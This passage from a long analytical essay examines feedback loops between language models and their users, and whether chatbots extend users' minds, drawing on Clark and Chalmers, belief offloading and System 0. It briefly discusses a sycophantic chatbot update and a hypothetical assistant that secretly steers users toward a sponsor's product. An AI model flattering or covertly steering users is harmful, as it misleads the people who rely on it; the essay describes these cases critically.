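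The researchers call this early-stage evidence and list several other explanations. Users may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other. Four months of GPT-4 data are missing. People who find a chatbot unhelpful stop using it, which changes the mix of users who remain. A hidden cause that happened to coincide with an update could also explain a trend over time. The researchers write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops" in diversity.

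Even if the updates did cause the drops, diversity could have fallen without the model having learned anything from its users. A new version may refuse different requests, or be better at some tasks than the old one, and people will adjust what they ask. Qiu and colleagues don't know how much of each version's training data came from people whom an earlier version had influenced, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations at all. The data are therefore evidence about whether people's messages change when the model does, but they don't show that people's changed ideas had shaped the new version.

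### Why simulated people are a poor substitute

Following real people through several model versions is slow and expensive, so researchers often simulate them. In the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano with different opinions consulted an expert played by the same model, and their opinions converged.

The instructions made that outcome likely. They told each simulated person that the expert was knowledgeable and how much to trust it. They also required an unambiguous stance and did not allow calling the question complex. The expert had to choose one of the beliefs already present in the group. Under these rules, the group had few ways to stay divided and little chance of hearing a new idea. The result held across eight runs, but all eight used these basic rules.

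The simulated people were also very easy to persuade. In one published exchange, an agent starts out believing that the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg lost her legacy because pride kept her from retiring earlier. Its trust in the expert is only "slightly elevated", yet after one short reply it decides that her resilience justified staying. By comparison, real people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete shifted their views by about half a point on a five-point scale.

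Giving agents different identities may not make them behave like different people. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies et al., 2026) reports 2,560 simulations, each with 48 agents that judged a medical statement and then saw what their neighbours thought. Giving the agents different roles, such as physician or mathematician, changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on how far the group came to agree. Replacing some of the agents' underlying models with versions trained for particular fields had a large effect.

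These were small models judging facts about drugs, so the results could differ for political opinions. Still, they suggest that 100 characters played by one model are closer to one model answering 100 times than to 100 people. Savcisens and colleagues also reproduced the level of agreement with a simple statistical rule based on an agent's current belief and how common each belief was in the group. Using a language model to play the people may therefore make a simulation look more realistic without predicting much more than an equation would.

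### Has anyone closed the loop with a language model?

In hiring experiments reported in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), people mirrored a moderately biased AI's racial preferences. This supports one link in the cycle the paper describes, in which biased answers shape people's decisions, the results enter new training data, and each new model is therefore more biased than the last. The paper presents the whole cycle as established but doesn't test it.

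As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how a language model changed people, retrained the model on data from those people, and then tested the new version. Several recent studies cover parts of this loop.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, come closest to testing the whole loop. They start from an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. They then trained two copies of the same model on artificial feedback based on real survey answers. For one copy, 90% of the feedback reflected Democrats' views and 10% Republicans', and for the other the proportions were reversed.

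The two copies gave different answers to 12% of 160 new political questions for one family of models, 21% for another and 41% for a third. Chance in training may explain some of this disagreement, but on average the copies differed in the expected political direction in every run. The 90/10 split is deliberately extreme, and gentler training produced much smaller differences. In another test with a very small model, fully mixing the two audiences' feedback reduced disagreement from 32% to 4%.

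Finally, the researchers combined people's choices and the models' learning in a simulation. Small initial differences between the models attracted different audiences, whose feedback made the models differ more. But this loop depends on which model people choose, and the survey answers used for the feedback didn't come from people whose opinions these models had changed.

The result also complicates the case for having many separate AIs. Separate models weaken the lock-in that comes from everyone feeding a single AI, but if their audiences differ politically, each model may drift towards its own audience's views. Pooling feedback prevents that drift by making the models learn from the same people again.

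In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a language model on people's reactions to robot gestures it had generated. Participants watched videos of the gestures over five rounds, and feedback from each round helped train the model for the next. The researchers compared ratings between rounds to see whether the gestures improved, but didn't test whether the viewers' taste had changed, which could in principle also raise the ratings.

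*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) examines the fast loop through a communication game that paired people with each other, people with GPT-5, and GPT-5 with itself. According to the paper's full title, people and models both learn to form conventions, "just not with each other". Mutual adaptation within a conversation is therefore not automatic, even though people readily pick up a chatbot's word for a mug.

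Other experiments pass a text or a strategy along a chain without retraining a model. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) divides the planning, writing, reviewing and revising of a text between people and AI. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) examines whether people pass a machine-discovered strategy on to later participants. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) does retrain a small language model repeatedly, but on machine-written biographies and with no people involved between rounds.

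The table shows which links the main studies cover.

| Study | People influence the model | The model influences people | Those people influence a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glickman and Sharot, dots and pictures | No | Yes | No |
| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Assumed | Suggested by changes in subjects | Assumed |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Yes, with artificial feedback | Only their choice of model | Only in a simulation |
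| *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Not measured | Retrained, but influence on people unknown |
| *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* | Only within a game | Only within a game | No |

A proper test would need two versions of the next model. Researchers could train one on text or ratings from people who had used the current model for some weeks, and the other on the same amount from similar people who hadn't. New participants would then each use one version. If only the first version made them more biased or more alike, the current model's influence would have reached the next model through its users. Without the second version, any change might just be due to extra training.

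This would take little more than another network and a few more groups of participants for the faces task. Törnberg and colleagues have shown that small language models are cheap enough to retrain many times, so the main expense would be keeping people in the experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials on their own chatbots, and that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Such a trial should also run for several rounds, because an effect can reverse, as it did when the use of "delve" in podcasts rose and then fell.

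## Is the model part of the user's mind, or something the user depends on?

Someone who works with a chatbot every day could be a separate thinker with a powerful tool or one part of a larger thinking system. Which is true depends on what counts as part of a mind, so even an experiment that ran the whole loop between human thought and AI output wouldn't settle the question.

Philosophers were debating this question long before chatbots, often in response to *The extended mind*, a short article in which Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a person's mind can include things outside her body. Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

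### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers began with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination in about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen in about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits. If a brain implant turned shapes as fast as the button, we would presumably count its work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat it differently because it is outside her skull. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

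Their other example concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. We would say Inga believed the museum was there even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

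Clark and Chalmers reject the reply that Otto only believes that his notebook contains the address. They think this adds a needless step to the explanation of his behaviour. Otto uses the notebook so constantly that mentioning it explains nothing more, just as we don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

Clark and Chalmers think four features make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant, he can easily get the information, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this past endorsement, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

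### Autocomplete, a chatbot and a long-term assistant

The table applies these conditions to three ways of using AI.

| Condition | Autocomplete | A chatbot someone asks now and then | An assistant with years of stored notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She nearly always consults it | Only while typing | No | Possibly, on some subjects |
| She can easily get at the information | She gets suggestions but can't look things up | Yes | Yes |
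| She accepts it automatically | Sometimes | Often | Depends on the user |
| She endorsed it in the past | No | No | Only what she entered or approved |

Autocomplete is closer to Tetris than to Otto's notebook, because finishing a sentence is certainly thinking when it happens in the head. Autocomplete doesn't store the writer's beliefs as the notebook stores Otto's, and writers interviewed about biased autocomplete asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion instead of accepting it automatically. Clark and Chalmers say that a Scrabble player who rearranges her tiles to find a word is thinking with the tiles. Unlike the tiles, though, biased autocomplete favours one side of a debate, such as the one about the death penalty.

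A chatbot used occasionally resembles a guidebook that Otto consults once, which Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to count as part of his mind. They thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions too, unless someone relied on it and trusted it to an unusual degree. One sign of such reliance is that a person seldom answers "I don't know" without looking. In the film experiments, people who could consult an AI seldom gave that answer. The AI was nearly always wrong, but its answers could still count as the users' beliefs, just as Otto would still have a belief if he had mistakenly written down 51st Street. However, relying on an AI for a few minutes in an experiment is very different from carrying a notebook for years.

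The long-term assistant is the hardest case because it holds different kinds of information. The woman who has planned her father's care with a chatbot may have typed in his medicines herself and checked that list before every decision since. If so, the list meets all four conditions as well as Otto's address does. The assistant may also have saved its own summary of what she said, such as a note that her brother is unreliable after she complained about him once. She never endorsed that note. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open.

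New advice can't meet the past-endorsement condition, because it didn't exist before she asked. Without the condition, if she always asks and always accepts the answer, she would, oddly, already believe things the assistant hasn't yet written. Otto's entry also stays the same whenever he opens the notebook, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. If it does, there is no single belief she could have held beforehand.

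### Clark's case for AI

Clark is willing to accept that people with extended minds already "know" a great deal that they haven't yet looked up. But he thinks this holds only if the brain itself knows roughly what information is available outside it, how reliable that information is, how to combine it with other knowledge and how to get it when needed. He expects more personalised forms of AI to meet these requirements and become routine extensions of people's minds.

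Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) find in *ChatGPT, extended* that philosophers studying the extended mind and engineers building the next language models are converging on some of the same ideas. One of the paper's topics is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored documents and gives them to the model before it answers. When the documents are the user's own, such a system is closer to Otto's notebook than a model alone is, because it supplies some information the user chose to keep.

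Clark doesn't regard extension as good or bad in itself. He told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", and he worries about what happens to people if the online services they think with become unavailable.

A skilled user can meet Clark's requirements. An accountant who knows which tax questions a chatbot gets wrong can combine its answers with her own knowledge, much as she allows for her poor memory for dates. Many people don't meet them, including participants in the experiments on cognitive surrender who were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. By Clark's standard, much everyday chatbot use doesn't count as extending the user's mind.

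### Coupled to a mind or part of it?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind isn't the same as being part of it. Thinking soon stops if the heart fails to supply the brain with blood, but that doesn't make the heart part of the mind. A chatbot could likewise affect every decision a person makes and still be separate from her mind.

Clark and Chalmers can reply that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because it holds the address, which his heart doesn't do, and that coupling alone wouldn't be enough. This reply works for Otto, but it doesn't help anyone who argues that people and models have merged because they shape each other, since mutual influence is only coupling.

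Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning of their own, while ink marks mean something only because people use them that way. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar distinction about AI. A stop sign doesn't understand that it is there to prevent crashes. If an AI learned from traffic data where to put new signs, the purpose of those signs would still come from people. This distinction keeps the model out of the user's mind only if every part of a thinking system must have meaning of its own. That requirement seems too strict, since single brain cells presumably don't meet it.

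The parity principle itself raises a harder problem for chatbots. Suppose someone heard a model's replies in her head as soon as she wondered about something. She might experience them as another person's remarks and still have to decide whether to believe them. The model's work could then count as thinking, but not as her thinking.

### Scaffolding and testimony

The philosopher Kim Sterelny prefers to describe outside aids as scaffolding. A notebook or a library can support a person's thinking without becoming part of her mind, just as a builder's scaffolding helps put up a wall without becoming part of it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that he considers how far a resource is tailored to one person rather than interchangeable with others like it. A new chatbot account is about as interchangeable as a library book, but someone whose assistant has years of her notes would lose a lot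 by switching.

Scaffolding can explain everything that researchers have measured, including the drop in performance when the aid disappears. Clark and Chalmers would say that it adds a needless step by explaining a user's behaviour through her beliefs about the chatbot. But for most users, those beliefs do help explain behaviour. If a woman reads that her chatbot often gets train times wrong, she stops relying on the time it gave her, because she was treating it as a source all along. Otto might occasionally doubt an entry in his notebook, but he couldn't get through the day if he doubted the whole notebook.

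Calling the chatbot a source suggests comparing it instead to a person who gives testimony. People learn from a pharmacist without her becoming part of their minds, and they can ask her for reasons or disagree. *The synthetic position* argues that a chatbot differs from earlier digital technology because it is itself a conversation partner, whereas the internet mostly connected people to other people's voices.

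According to Clark and Chalmers, a conversation partner could be part of someone's mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory may do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, and a waiter may keep track of a regular customer's favourite meals. Clark and Chalmers require a high degree of trust, reliance and access. Few people have that relationship with a chatbot, though some may have it on one subject.

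A chatbot also differs from a human source. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that a model does more than pass on a belief that someone else holds, because it generates or frames claims in ways the user wouldn't have come up with herself. A patient who doubts a pharmacist's advice can ask what it is based on and complain if it was careless. If she questions a chatbot, it may write a new justification, possibly for a view that nobody ever held.

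Testimony still seems the better description of most chatbot use today, because people ask specific questions and can accept one answer and reject the next. It fits less well when suggestions appear mid-sentence, before the writer has asked anything.

### When a company changes the model

Otto decides what goes into his notebook, but a company can change a model overnight. If ChatGPT had been part of its users' minds, OpenAI would have altered those minds twice in about a week without asking, first by releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update and then by withdrawing it.

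On the extended view of the mind, objects outside the body can help make up a person's beliefs and memories. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's environment may therefore sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, an implication some people will take as proof that the view is absurd. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* examines what the view would mean for the right to mental integrity. If the view is right, updating a long-term assistant might require something closer to a patient's consent to treatment than to ticking a box.

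Clark and Chalmers also argued that the risk of tampering doesn't disqualify the notebook, because a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, and the mere possibility doesn't take away her beliefs. That reply is weaker for commercial chatbots, which companies routinely change. In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition for a tool to count as part of the mind. Otto can maintain his own notebook, while the user of an online chatbot largely depends on the company to maintain it. This objection doesn't apply to a model that a user downloads and runs on her own computer.

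Interests hidden from the user are a bigger problem than abrupt updates. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner hesitating over the wine list when her AI glasses whisper the name of a wine. It goes with the fish and suits her taste, and she might well have chosen it herself. The same is true of two other wines on the list, but this one's producer had paid for the recommendation. They call a market in such recommendations an "intention economy", by analogy with the attention economy of social media.

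Their example also undermines a common test for extension, which is whether a person can use a tool without noticing it. With a pencil, not noticing is a good sign that the tool is doing what the person intends. But a smart racket that corrects a tennis player's swing may feel just as natural while partly deciding where the ball goes. Participants who denied that a slanted autocomplete had influenced them were in much the same position. An assistant that feels like part of the user may be well integrated, or may be steering the user unnoticed.

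### System 0

Several researchers have tried to describe AI as something between a tool and a part of the mind. In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) place AI before intuitive and deliberate thinking, which Kahneman calls System 1 and System 2. Their System 0 arises from interaction between people and many AI systems, and it prepares the information people then think about. For instance, a borrower may ask a chatbot about mortgages and get five considerations. Her intuitions and her careful reasoning both start from those five, and she may never think of anything the chatbot left out.

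Chiriatti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that System 0 shapes what goes into a person's thinking "rather than simply extending" it. *System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI does meet key conditions for extending the mind. These conditions, taken from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, include reliability, trust, transparency and how closely the tool is fitted to the individual. The paper also describes a paradox in which AI expands what people can do but may narrow their thinking through sycophancy and amplified bias.

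Whether AI meets these conditions depends on who is using it and for what. People's trust in a system can fail to match its reliability, as it did in the film experiments. This literature uses "transparency" in two senses. A chatbot is transparent in the sense that people can use it without thinking about the interface, but they can't see how it arrived at an answer. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness and describe language models more modestly, as cognitive artefacts with many functions.

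The claim that System 0 prepares information for the user is more convincing, and it doesn't require the AI to be part of anyone's mind. A newspaper editor also decides what readers think about, without being part of their minds. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education (2026)* reports a discussion in which participants worried that this role leaves people open to manipulation through developers' design choices. That worry would be the same whether System 0 is inside the mind or outside it.

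The label "System 0" is also used inconsistently. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) applies it to all external supports for thinking, including media, so it is hard to say what the term excludes. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) applies it to bodily processes that come before thought. That paper uses "System 3" to mean collective intelligence, whereas Tri-System Theory uses it to mean AI.

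In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Jara-Ettinger asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are really so different from those who do. This is a fair challenge to the claim that AI adds a new layer to the mind, but chatbots are still new, and people who never use one still read and hear what others have taken from them.

### Midtended cognition

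Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that existing theories overlook what is new about generative AI. In their opening example, someone at a conference is trying to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too abstruse, and can't think of the word "abstruse". A colleague suggests it, and the speaker finishes the sentence. The speaker already held the opinion, but someone else supplied part of its expression. An AI could do this continually.

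Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended" cognition for thinking that falls between what a person intends from within and what she does through outside materials. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become an essential part of something she is intentionally making and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. Otto's notebook doesn't qualify because it only holds what he wrote. The researchers compare generative AI to clay that changes shape by anticipating the potter's hands.

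*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* describes such cases along two dimensions, depth and width. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interlock. Asking for a complete image or email is shallow and closer to conversation. Midtended cognition happens at a finer scale, such as single words or notes, and direct connections to the body and brain are deeper still. Width is how much of the person's context the system draws on, from the last word she typed to everything she has ever written and read. Jazz musicians who improvise together reach a similar depth without AI, and greater width if they have played together for years.

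This account fits writing with autocomplete better than the notebook or the pharmacist. It also explains why people accept suggestions for different reasons. A writer may accept one because it is the word she was looking for, because she is lazy, or because she is afraid her own sentence would be worse.

The definition is weak in relying on the sense of authorship. People often misremember a chatbot's ideas as their own, so the feeling can be mistaken. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that it doesn't guarantee an authentic product. But then the definition covers both a writer who finds the word she was looking for and one whom a sponsor has steered to its brand, and neither writer has the facts about the system needed to tell the two cases apart. The definition also doesn't answer Adams and Aizawa's objection, because it assumes that a contribution can be an essential part of someone's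 thinking rather than just an influence on it.

### Models as libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and reject the view that a model is a second thinker. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing into something people can query and rearrange.

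On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the people who rated the model's answers, though the chatbot's manner hides them. Farrell and colleagues think people find it hard to reason about such large systems and so imagine them as characters, as they do when they talk about what the market wants.

They also argue that models have no conception of truth and falsity, and that making them larger won't turn them into agents that explore the world and revise their beliefs. Developers now connect models to tools that let them run code, inspect the results and try again, so the contrast with agents is less sharp than it was in early 2025. But *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay that builds on the earlier paper, still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

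If Farrell and colleagues are right, a person and a model can't be two thinkers who have merged, because only the person is a thinker. This doesn't settle whether the model could be part of the person's mind, since Otto's notebook isn't an agent either. But comparing models to earlier cultural technologies does change what people should worry about. Those technologies raised fears of misinformation and uniformity, and societies responded with editors, peer review, libel laws and regulators, which took sustained effort to establish. An individual user can't provide any of these by being more careful.

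### Belief offloading

Guingrich and colleagues focus on what happens to a person's beliefs, whether or not the AI is part of her mind. They define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief. A full case meets three conditions: the person believes something partly because of how the AI presented it, she then reasons from it or acts on it, and the belief persists and guides her later in other situations.

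Their example is someone new to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and she starts shopping there regularly. Her friends come to see her as rather posh, and she may too. Months later one of them mentions ALDI, a cheaper shop that she would have preferred if she had thought about it. If the chatbot had instead compared shops by distance, quality and price, and she had used the comparison to choose ALDI, she would have offloaded only the search. Guingrich and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, in which the AI does the research and the person decides what to believe.

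One offloaded belief can also lead to others. Someone who accepts a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable will believe many things because those sources reported them, even if she never asks the chatbot about them.

The paper is theoretical and offers no measurements, and its definition isn't quite consistent. It first requires all three conditions but later allows that the first two may be enough, with persistence marking a more advanced stage. The definition also covers two opposite situations. The newcomer has internalised her belief and would keep shopping at Waitrose without the chatbot. Another user's belief that her partner is inconsiderate might last only as long as a chatbot keeps confirming it. Only that user resembles Otto, whose belief depends on something outside him. As a remedy, switching the chatbot off could end the second user's belief but not the newcomer's.

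### Where the thinking happens, who controls it and who answers for it

People who say that humans and AI are fusing often treat three questions as one: where the thinking happens, who controls it, and who is responsible for the result. Clark and Chalmers asked the first. The answers can differ within a single case.

Where thinking takes place doesn't determine how much control a person has over it. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's thinking takes place partly in his notebook, but he decides what to write and when to look. He therefore has cognitive agency, meaning control over which questions to ask, which reasons to accept and which conclusions to endorse. The newcomer at Waitrose does all her thinking in her own head, but she has less control over this belief because she never considered the reasons for it.

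A person can also keep one kind of control and lose another. The writers with a biased autocomplete approved every sentence, but many of their topics came from the suggestions. A manager who asks an AI a question and adopts whatever it recommends has chosen the topic but not evaluated the answer. Describing both as "fused" with a model would obscure what each should do differently.

Responsibility doesn't depend on whether the model is part of the user's mind. A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for its contents whether she wrote it, asked a junior colleague to write it or copied it from a chatbot. Wharton Executive Education (2026) considers the risk of surrendering judgement greatest in fields such as law and health care, where accountability is essential. People in these fields have to be able to defend their decisions, which is hard if the reasons were never their own.

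Guingrich and colleagues treat a belief as a stance its holder must answer for, even if she didn't choose to acquire it. They leave open how to divide responsibility among users, designers and institutions when a belief spreads through many people. The division should probably depend on who could have known about it and prevented it. A user who ignored a clear warning has less excuse than one whose assistant was secretly tuned to favour an advertiser.

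Even if the model is part of the user's mind, that doesn't settle who is responsible for its mistakes. A company could argue that the mistakes are the user's because the model is part of her, and the user could argue that she didn't make the decision because the whole system did. Neither conclusion follows, because other people can share responsibility for what happens in someone's mind. If a surgeon tampered with a woman's memory and she walked to the wrong street as a result, nobody would blame her.

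### Depending on part of one's own mind

Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, so he depends on it as much as anyone depends on a tool. If dependence by definition requires a thinker separate from the tool, the notebook can't be both something he depends on and part of his mind. But he still can't manage without it, which is what people fear about dependence.

In Clark and Chalmers's theory, when someone loses the outside component of a thinking system, her competence drops, just as it would if she lost part of her brain. So switching a chatbot off doesn't show whether it was part of her mind.

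Extending the mind also doesn't guarantee that someone is better off. Otto had already lost much of his memory, so the notebook gave him back something he couldn't otherwise have. Suppose Inga also started using a notebook for everything and let her healthy memory decline. On Clark and Chalmers's view, her mind would still contain the museum's address, but she would have replaced a good memory with a notebook she could lose.

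Students face Inga's choice more often than Otto's. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that an AI can extend thinking because it can build and assess arguments, but that this ability also lets students skip the effort that would have taught them to do so. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, also start from the theory of extended cognition but warn that AI is likely to replace some of students' mental activity.

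### Could a population and its models think together?

A whole population and its models might be a better candidate for a joint thinker than the one person with one model considered so far, since the slow loop runs through all of them. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes two relevant theories. The extended mind is about when an outside resource becomes part of one person's thinking. Distributed cognition is about how people, objects and established practices share mental work, without assigning it to any single person. On a hospital ward, for example, nurses, charts and alarms together keep track of a patient, though nobody has all the information.

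A population and its models share mental work in this sense. People discover things and write them down, models condense and rearrange the writing, and other people use what the models produce and write more. *System 0/1/2/3* places collective intelligence of this general kind at its top level, where societies adapt much more slowly than an individual mind works.

Calling the population a thinker is a stronger claim than that. The nurses share a task and notice when a chart contradicts the patient in front of them. A population has no common task, its members disagree about most things, and nothing ensures that a correction in one place reaches the rest. Markets also combine what millions of people know, but few people think a market has beliefs. A research field that uses models to generate hypotheses, tests those hypotheses and publishes the failures would be a more plausible joint thinker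 than everyone who uses ChatGPT. Even then, calling the field a thinker may add little to a description of who does what.

The dependence is also unequal. Models depend on human writing, ratings and questions, and many people now depend on models, but a model doesn't depend on any particular user. The lock-in equations illustrate this imbalance. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product that determines whether beliefs lock in is 1. Removing one user lowers it to 0.99, while removing the AI lowers it to 0, because these users never talk to each other.

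A chatbot doesn't depend on its user the way the partners in Clark and Chalmers's interdependent couple depend on each other. Each partner would lose part of their memory if the other left. If the woman planning her father's care closed her account, she would lose months of organized thoughts, but the model would go on answering everyone else as before.
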